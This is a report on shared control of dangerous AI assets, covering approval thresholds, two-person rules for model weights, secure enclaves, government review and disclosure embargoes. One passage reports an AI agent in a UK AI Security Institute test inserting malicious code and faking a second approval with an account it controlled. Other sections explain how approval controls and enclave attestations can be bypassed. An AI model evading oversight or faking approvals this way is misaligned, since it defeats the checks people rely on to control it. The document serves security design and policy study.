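Whether a lower breach rate justifies more lockouts depends on how harmful a breach is compared with a lockout. With five key-holders, raising the threshold from three to four increases the lockout rate by 2.14 percentage points and reduces the breach rate by 0.0077 points. If rightful requests and attacks are equally common, the change is worthwhile only when a breach is at least 279 times as harmful as a lockout.

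The economist Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the problem for any number of independent, identical members. Let β be the cost of a breach divided by the cost of a lockout, multiplied by the number of attacks per rightful request. Let t = (1 − u)/c and r = u/(1 − c). The best threshold is the smallest whole number that is at least (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example t is 47.5 and r is about 0.051, so with five key-holders and β = 1 the formula gives 2.18, and the best threshold is three. Other values of β give:

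| β | Best threshold out of five |
|---|---|
| Below about 1/3,100 | 1 |
| 1/3,100 to 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.3 to 279 | 3 |
| 279 to about 260,000 | 4 |
| Above about 260,000 | 5 |

The ranges are wide, so the parties need only a rough estimate of the costs. A shared cause of breaches barely changes these ranges, because its probability is the same at every threshold, but it does change where effort is best spent. Halving the 1 percent chance of a shared cause would prevent about 65 times as many breaches as raising the number of required approvals from three to four.

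The best threshold can also change over time. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) models an owner who loses the money if a thief takes it or if the owner is locked out. Because owners gradually lose their keys, the best threshold in the model usually falls after a set period. If attackers gain access much faster than owners lose it, the threshold should rise instead. A falling threshold seems reasonable for a hazardous finding that others will probably make within months, since releasing it then does less additional harm. It is more dangerous for weights that stay valuable for years, because an attacker could wait for the threshold to fall.

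### Weights, warnings and shutdowns

A high threshold is usually right for sending a copy of model weights to another organisation, because a leak is permanent and a week's delay may set work back by only a week. If a leak is 10,000 times as bad as a lockout, the best rule in the example is 4-of-5.

A defensive warning is more urgent. Suppose the lab wants to tell vaccine makers which pathogen its model can help produce, without revealing the prompts. A mistaken warning might cause some alarm and give away a little information, but blocking a warning could leave people unprotected. If blocking a warning is ten times as bad as sending a mistaken one, a 2-of-5 rule is best.

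An emergency shutdown may need only one approval. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems quickly, and that this is fairly straightforward while the systems are confined to data centres. A delay that lets a system spread could therefore be far worse than an unnecessary shutdown.

The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares the power to stop something to the red button on an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Any one person could have pressed the button, but nobody present treated it as their responsibility, so a one-person rule works better if someone is on duty to use it. Unneeded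 stops are also risky, since a sudden halt can injure riders.

Stopping and restarting can have different thresholds. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any staff member of a government-led AI project who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a pause. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and resuming training would need a safety case and a supermajority of the project's board.

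The parties can also make stopping easier by requiring approval to continue. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes chips that run an AI system only with a signed licence that expires, and suggests that a group of stakeholder representatives could share the signing key. If four of five representatives must renew the licence, any two can stop the system by refusing, but only when the current licence expires. If each representative is absent 5 percent of the time, about one renewal in 44 would fail even though nobody objected.

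## Two-person approval for model weights inside one company

AI companies already require employees to get a colleague's consent before accessing model weights. This release condition is a two-person rule, a practice that long predates AI and requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action.

The best-known two-person rule applies to American nuclear weapons. The US armed forces require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

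Intelligence agencies later brought the idea to computers. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked many of its secret files. Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, announced a two-person rule for system administrators, who can often access almost any file on the machines they manage. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had completed only some of its post-leak security reforms and did not consistently lock its server racks.

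### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its version of two-person approval in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3 is a set of safeguards that the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two-party control is one of more than 100 new security measures in the set.

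An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who they are, so a stolen password is not enough. They then give a reason for the request. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, which prevents anyone from collecting approvals in advance. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account should therefore usually be unable to open the weights. The security team also has fewer open sessions to watch.

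Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 employees can request access to the weights, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of having their account stolen. If one account were enough to open the weights, the chance of the weights being stolen in a given year would be about 22 percent. If two-person approval means the thief needs two accounts, one to request access and one to approve it, the chance falls to 2.6 percent. This assumes that account thefts are independent and that honest colleagues refuse every request from a stolen account.

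Anthropic claims less for the two-party control when the thief is an employee. Its standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the control would stop the employees who can use the two-party system, though it still hinders them.

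In 2025, the company also listed exceptions to its controls, and ways of bypassing them, among the problems it still had to reduce. Some exceptions are hard to avoid. The servers that answer customers routinely load the weights, and it is impractical for a colleague to approve every load, so someone who controls such a server may not need approval. Many of these servers belong to cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access.

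An attacker could also rewrite the software that enforces the rule. Anthropic therefore requires additional reviews of some changes to its security code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

Anthropic still had two-party control in place when it published a risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, notes that the company's report lists two-party control among ten protections for weights. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new hacking methods remained out of scope, and Anthropic acknowledged that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop them. The company redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party control is one of them.

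The rule also does not cover people who use a model without accessing its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its model service, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The contractors did not need a second person's approval because they never accessed the weights.

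Other developers have described similar rules in less detail. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage holding its model weights requires approval from more than one person. One security level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* that year included changes to internal tools so that people outside the core research team could not access raw weights on their own authority. The 2025 version refers to RAND's security levels instead of listing measures.

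### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

Outsiders can use RAND's security levels to see which attackers a measure such as two-party control might stop. RAND (2024) based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures it adds for access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
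| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, fewer people with access, and software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data and protection for logs, both built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with access, and a completely isolated network |

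Approval by a second person first appears at SL3, the first level that takes insiders into account. Anthropic's two-party control is an SL3 measure, but the company's 2025 standard covers fewer insiders than SL3 does.

The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. In the earlier example, having 20 employees instead of 50 lowers the yearly chance that a thief controls two accounts from 2.6 percent to about 0.45 percent. RAND suggests that a company can ease the conflict with software that lets people work with a model without being able to copy it, since few tasks require reading the full weights.

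RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants AI companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

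The draft calls for dual authorisation (a two-person rule) mainly on operations that involve "covered models" or the cryptographic keys protecting them. Covered models are those a company decides need SL5 protection. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearances. A company can enforce dual authorisation with approval software or by splitting a key.

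Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network, and only holders of the highest clearance may enter without an escort. This covers actions that approval software can't detect, such as opening a server or plugging in a drive.

Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval especially important because private companies have limited means of vetting their staff. A custodian fills in a long disclosure form, is interviewed and is screened again every 13 months, but the company can use only sources legally open to private employers. Their draft leaves open whether this is enough without government help. Requiring a second person partly makes up for weak vetting, but both people have passed the same checks, so a well-prepared foreign intelligence service might place or recruit two.

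The same approach can protect weights from tampering. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry that someone could swap a model for a copy with hidden behaviours. They propose requiring several people to approve a model before it goes into service, and separately checking that the weights in use are the approved ones.

### Nurses who check each other

All of these rules rely on the second person to examine the request. There seems to be no public data on how often approvers at AI companies do this, but hospitals have used two-person checks on medicines for decades, and researchers have observed them closely.

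The largest direct test is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), by Westbrook and colleagues. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers noted whether a second nurse checked each dose and whether the check was independent or "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could sway the second. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

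Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses skipped it or left it incomplete for only 6.5 percent of them. But 92.5 percent of the required checks were primed, and only 36 doses, or 1 percent, received an independent one. The required checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each and may not have reduced errors at all. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check than without, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher.

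Second checks had better results when nurses chose to make them. The policy left the decision to nurses for 1,577 doses, and they asked for a second check on about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Nurses who ask for help probably want a real answer, which would explain the difference, but the nurses and drugs involved may also have differed in other ways. Independent checks were so rare that we can learn almost nothing from the study about how well they work.

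The wider literature on double-checking medication is weak. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues found 13 studies for their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a 29 percent drop that the researchers doubted mattered much to patients. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

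Nurses' accounts help explain the poor results. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, researchers found that primed checks had developed to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures, and judged them "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been correct on a previous day. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague hinder double-checking. They also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question senior ones.

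An engineer who asks for the same weights every morning could wear down a colleague's attention in a similar way. The approver's job is harder than the nurse's in one respect, because the approver may face a thief who is trying to look honest, rather than a colleague who has made a mistake. The thief also writes the justification that the approver reads before deciding. If approvers grant half of the requests that come from stolen accounts, the yearly risk in the example with 50 employees rises from 2.6 percent to about 12 percent. That removes much of the benefit of a second person, though the risk is still lower than the 22 percent without one.

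### Extra guards who make each other careless

Adding a second person can even reduce security. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). People who know that someone else is also watching may watch less carefully, managers who feel safer may take more risks, and each additional guard might steal the material.

Adding a second reviewer can let more bad requests through if each reviewer relies on the other to catch them. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80 percent of bad requests, but each member of a pair catches only 50 percent. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for the single reviewer. Each must catch more than about 55 percent for the second reviewer to help. In practice the threshold is probably higher, because the same convincing lie is likely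 to fool both.

Sagan's concern that an additional guard might steal applies less to two-party control. Unlike a guard inside a vault, a second approver can't act alone, as long as the right to approve doesn't also grant access to the weights. His argument about carelessness applies in full, to both the requester and the approver. An engineer who expects a colleague to catch mistakes may ask for more access than the work requires.

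### Independent checks, rotation and logs

Defenders of two-person rules can answer that most of these failures come from poor checks, which a company can improve. Before reading the justification, an approver could see which files the request covers, from which machine, and whether the requester has a task that needs them. The approver could then call the requester on a known number, which would expose many stolen accounts. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double-checks for high-risk situations and giving staff enough time to do them. For weights, that would mean a quick check before running an approved test and a slow, thorough one before copying the file.

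Two-person approval is also more secure when the requester cannot choose the approver. Suppose a company has 20 possible approvers and each has a 5 percent chance of being someone who approves every request. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one such person exists, and a thief who can choose will look for them. If the software assigns an approver at random and does not let the requester ask for another, the thief's chance of getting such an approver falls to 5 percent. NIST, whose guidance the SL5 draft reproduces, advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

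Investigators can use logs to find out who approved what, and the prospect of being investigated may deter a rogue employee. But a log shows that someone signed, and in the hospital study a signature was rarely a sign of an independent check. A log can also fail at the same time as the control it records. According to rud.is, Anthropic ran traffic from its human-feedback contractors without its blocking biological filters from May 2025 to April 2026, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The approval log should therefore run on a separate system that the approvers and their managers cannot edit.

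The software must also make sure that the two approving accounts belong to two people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. In one run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to fake an approval. Open-source projects often accept accounts from strangers. Faking a second approver is harder at a company that issues physical keys in person, but an agent that gained control of two employees' computers while their keys were plugged in could try something similar.

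A company can test whether its approvers pay attention. RAND's SL4 includes occasional integrity tests of employees, and one such test could be a fake request with a plausible reason. If approvers grant most of these requests, the second signature adds little security. Outsiders would learn more from the share that approvers refuse than from a description of the software.

### Orders from above

With good checks, a second approver from the same company can stop a thief who has taken over one account, and has a fair chance of stopping one rogue employee. Two rogue employees working together can satisfy the two-person rule.

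The rule gives much weaker protection against a decision by management. Managers choose the approvers, set their pay and can dismiss them. They can also grant an exception or rewrite the policy, so that nobody has to break a rule. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. RAND's list of attack methods includes an outsider paying an organisation for access, often covertly, with the knowledge of some or all of its leaders.

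Even the SL5 draft relies on management, because the company decides which models to cover and its own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the protected rooms. Anthropic recognises the problem. Its 2026 policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

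A two-person rule still makes a bad order harder to carry out in secret, because at least one more employee has to know about it. That person can object, resign or tell a regulator. But a chief executive who expects an objection can ask a different employee who is more likely to agree.

Many of these decisions are legitimate. A company may properly decide to publish a model or send a copy to a partner, and the requirement for a colleague's approval was never meant to prevent that. The problem comes when the company's interests differ from the public's. If the lab in the earlier example kept the pathogen appendix under the control of two of its own employees, it could withhold a finding that vaccine makers needed, or release it to win attention, with both employees' approval. To prevent that, at least one required approver would have to be someone the lab cannot instruct or dismiss.

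## Control shared by separate organisations and governments

Even an approver that the lab cannot dismiss has no real veto if the lab can run the weights without that approver's consent. A government office has a much stronger veto if the lab keeps every copy of the weights encrypted and the office holds part of the key.

Even then, if the parts of the key are combined on the lab's own machine, the office could lose its veto the first time it approves any use of the key. A secure enclave is meant to prevent this by letting the office release its part of the key to a particular program instead of to the lab.

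### From measurement to key

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave proves what it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the lab and the office each hold part of the key to the weights, the procedure could go as follows:

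1. The lab starts the program that will run the model. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the program keeps in memory.
2. As the software loads, the machine measures each layer, from the firmware to the application, by computing its hash. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint, because even a tiny change to the program produces a different one.
3. The chip signs a report of these hashes. The report includes a random number that the office has just sent, so the lab cannot reuse an old report, and a public key that the enclave created when it started.
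4. The office checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program it approved.
5. If they all match, the office encrypts its part of the key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave can decrypt it. The lab sends its own part in the same way.
6. The enclave combines the parts, decrypts the weights and runs the program. When it shuts down, the temporary memory key disappears.

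If the lab adds a line of code that copies the weights to a disk, the hash changes and the office withholds its part.

The office also needs to know which program a hash stands for. Trask and colleagues recommend software that anyone can rebuild from public source code with an identical result each time. One honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's firmware, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for it.

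A program can be unsafe even if its hash matches the approved version. If the approved software accepts remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after the chip has signed the report. Review is harder still when each side's code contains trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

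An attacker who can physically reach the machine seems able to break these guarantees, although Trask and colleagues argue that this would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to collude. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They tapped a server's memory connection with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign their reports. A lab with such a signing key could forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the office would send its part of the key to that machine.

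Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states, but add that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. An office that relies on an enclave therefore has good reason to ask who can open the server, and perhaps to insist on cameras or a building that the lab does not control.

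### The OpenMined trials

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested enclaves with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a rehearsal in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's confidential tests.

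Each side supplied a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. The model and the questions went to the enclave only after both sides had reviewed and signed the code. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Microsoft's cloud.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) explains that the set-up hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. Anthropic could still read the code that fed the questions to the model, and the institute's side could see the model's architecture. Either side could refuse any computation, and the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both had approved.

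With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. If every test needed a new agreement that took this long to reach, thirty tests would require more than 13 hours of joint calls.

That could be a burden for outside evaluators, who often have days rather than weeks with a new model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite the trial as evidence that enclaves require all parties to be online at once, so one absent key-holder can delay a test.

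The trial did not include large models, which run on many processors at once. The timing of traffic between those processors might leak information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said the method still needed significant efficiency improvements before anyone could use it on the most advanced models.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used confidential model weights and prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, running on a single H100. The research institute AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The MLCommons prompts covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. According to OpenMined's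 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Google supplied the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system. Even so, this was better protection than the usual arrangement, in which evaluators send their prompts to the developer in plain text.

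Neither trial gave an outsider a veto over the model itself. The UK institute could withhold its questions, but Anthropic could have kept running its model for customers. The developer could also block any test it disliked. Beers and Toner see this as a weakness and suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research.

The office would have a veto over deployment only if the lab served customers exclusively from enclaves that need the office's part of the key. The office's server could release that part automatically to any approved version, much as SecureDNA's keyservers answer queries, so customers would notice little delay. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5 percent. The arrangement would inconvenience the lab's engineers more, because every update changes the hash and they might need the office's consent to fix a bug.

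### Other ways to divide a model

Before graphics processors had enclaves, researchers looked for ways to divide the model. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed giving each party some of a model's layers. An input would pass through the lab's layers and then the office's, and either party could stop the model by disconnecting its computer.

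If a model's layers are split between parties, one party could get around the split by training replacements for the layers it lacks. Martic and colleagues measured how much training this takes for image classifiers and game-playing agents. Replacing layers was harder for the agents, and the type and position of the missing layers mattered more than how many parameters they contained. They concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive. But splitting is a weak check on the lab that trained the model, because that lab has the data, the training recipe and probably some earlier copies.

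Secure multi-party computation goes further by keeping every weight split while the model runs. Suppose the arithmetic is again modulo 17, and a weight of 11 is split into 4, held by the lab, and 7, held by the office. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, the lab computes 4 × 3 = 12 and the office computes 7 × 3 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. The two results add up to 16, which equals 11 × 3 modulo 17. In a real model the parties would also keep this result split, because anyone who knew both the input and the result could work out the weight.

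Later steps multiply two hidden numbers, which takes more work. Suppose the parties want to multiply the hidden weight, 11, by a hidden value of 3. They need random numbers prepared in advance, say 5 and 9, along with their product, 45, which is 11 modulo 17. Each party holds only a share of these three numbers, so neither knows them. The parties then reveal the differences 11 − 5 = 6 and 3 − 9 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. These don't reveal the hidden values because 5 and 9 are random. The product is 11 + (6 × 9) + (11 × 5) + (6 × 11) = 186, or 16 modulo 17, and each party can compute its own part of that sum.

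Each such multiplication requires an exchange of messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each word. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token, a word or part of a word, from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 650-token answer would take more than two days. Later methods are faster but still far slower than an enclave.

Governments that distrust each other might prefer to control the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can limit which other chips the AI chip connects to. They also describe a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

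Four governments could share control of the secure processor if it accepted new firmware, the built-in software that sets its rules, only when three of them had signed it. No government could then loosen the rules alone, even for chips on its own territory. But the government that has the chips could spend years looking for a way past the casing. Security repairs would need signatures too, so a diplomatic quarrel could delay the repair of a known flaw.

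| Method | What it prevents | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Running an unapproved program on the weights, or reading them from memory | Trust in the manufacturer, and attacks by people who can reach the machine |
| Splitting by layers | One party running the whole model alone | A party may be able to retrain the missing layers |
| Secure multi-party computation | Any single party seeing the weights, even while the model runs | Very slow for large models |
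| Chips with co-signed firmware | One government changing the rules alone | Special hardware, and repairs that a dispute can block |

An enclave is currently the most practical of these options for a company and an outside body, provided that someone they both trust guards the machine.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Organisations can also share control by agreement, without a technical lock. Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and used its models, formed a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review new models for serious risks before release.

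In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had skipped this review in 2022, when it tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that a small test of Bing had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said the board had approved it later.

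OpenAI's own directors also learned of the test late. According to a 2025 account by Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal, one director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which the company's leaders had not mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, it turned out that the safety board had approved only one.

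The test was small, and no public evidence links it to serious harm. But Microsoft could run the model on its own computers, so the safety board could review the test only if somebody told it. Staff probably also learned from the later approval that skipping a review has few consequences. If the board had held part of a key, Microsoft would have had to ask the board before running the test.

### US government review in 2026

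A government can block a release by law without holding any key. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), agencies may not treat this part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence.

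Ten days later, the government used a different power, export controls, against two models that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it believed the concern was about a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

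The concern began with a warning from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). An unnamed US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, found Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Agency heads gradually approved further changes, and the models returned on 1 July.

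Some customers got access earlier. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. It called the limit temporary and objected to making it the long-term default.

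The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives some of its terms. During the 30-day review, developers must keep models in high-security environments, limit their employees' access and log who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration join the review, but the framework does not clearly define a national security risk. It also excludes open models, although publishing weights is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

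The review may be stricter than these public cases suggest. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not name the models, say how many there were, or give a source for this statement. Some of them may be the models already known from June.

### Joint control or one authority

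In one sense, the American system is a 2-of-2 rule. A model reaches the public only if its developer wants to release it and the government does not object.

The developer's and the government's powers differ more once the government has stopped a model. In June, Anthropic could propose fixes, but officials decided whether they were good enough, with no published test or deadline. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the system as involuntary licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion.

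The review involves less joint control than the number of agencies suggests. If the agency heads all follow the president's wishes, their approvals together provide little more of a check than one approval. According to Axios, the commerce secretary acted at Trump's direction when he told Anthropic about the June order.

There are good reasons to let one government make the final decision on release. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. A single authority can also act faster than a committee and stop a company that ignores its own safety board. But a government veto doesn't require secret criteria, and a government could still use it to block a model for political reasons.

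Other governments have even less say. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) covered a report that the White House wanted American systems secured before OpenAI and Anthropic shared their models with British testers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with any foreign government. A British institute that needs the US government's permission to test a model has no veto over that model. Britain could gain a veto by holding part of a key, or could at least bar the model from its own market.

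The US government also controls much of what the public learns from its reviews. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company whose model they reject may not learn exactly what the testers found.

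## Embargoes on dangerous findings

An enclave cannot control a finding after someone has read it, so people who share findings usually rely on an embargo, an agreement to keep the finding within a named group until a date or event. People who work in software security have the longest experience with embargoes. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used program, its users need a fix, but publishing the flaw before the fix is ready would help attackers.

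### Deadlines for software flaws

Most security researchers who find a software flaw follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the program), which confirms it and writes a patch. If the flaw affects several vendors, or the vendor does not reply, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact everyone involved and help them agree on a release date. The vendor releases the patch on that date, and the researcher publishes the details then or soon afterwards.

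If the finder of a software flaw needed the vendor's consent to publish, the vendor could keep the flaw secret indefinitely. It might well want to, since patches cost money and users can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. With a fixed deadline, the finder publishes by default when time runs out, so the vendor can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report. CERT/CC normally gives vendors 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives them 90.

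Project Zero's rules date mainly from 2021 and depend on the situation:

- **Ordinary flaw:** the vendor has 90 days to release a patch, plus up to 14 more if it can finish within them. If it misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.
- **Flaw patched in time:** Project Zero waits another 30 days after the patch, so that users can install it.
- **Flaw already under attack:** the vendor has seven days instead of 90.
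- **Early notice:** in July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, about a week after each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires. It gives no technical details.

Project Zero added the 14-day extension after a dispute with Microsoft. In January 2015, it had published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A finder has to accept some harm of this kind to keep its deadlines credible, because vendors would soon learn to ignore a deadline that was always extended.

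Publicity seems to speed up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and vendors fixed 93 percent of them. Their average repair time fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly the same period, though vendors may have become faster for other reasons too.

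### Spectre and Meltdown

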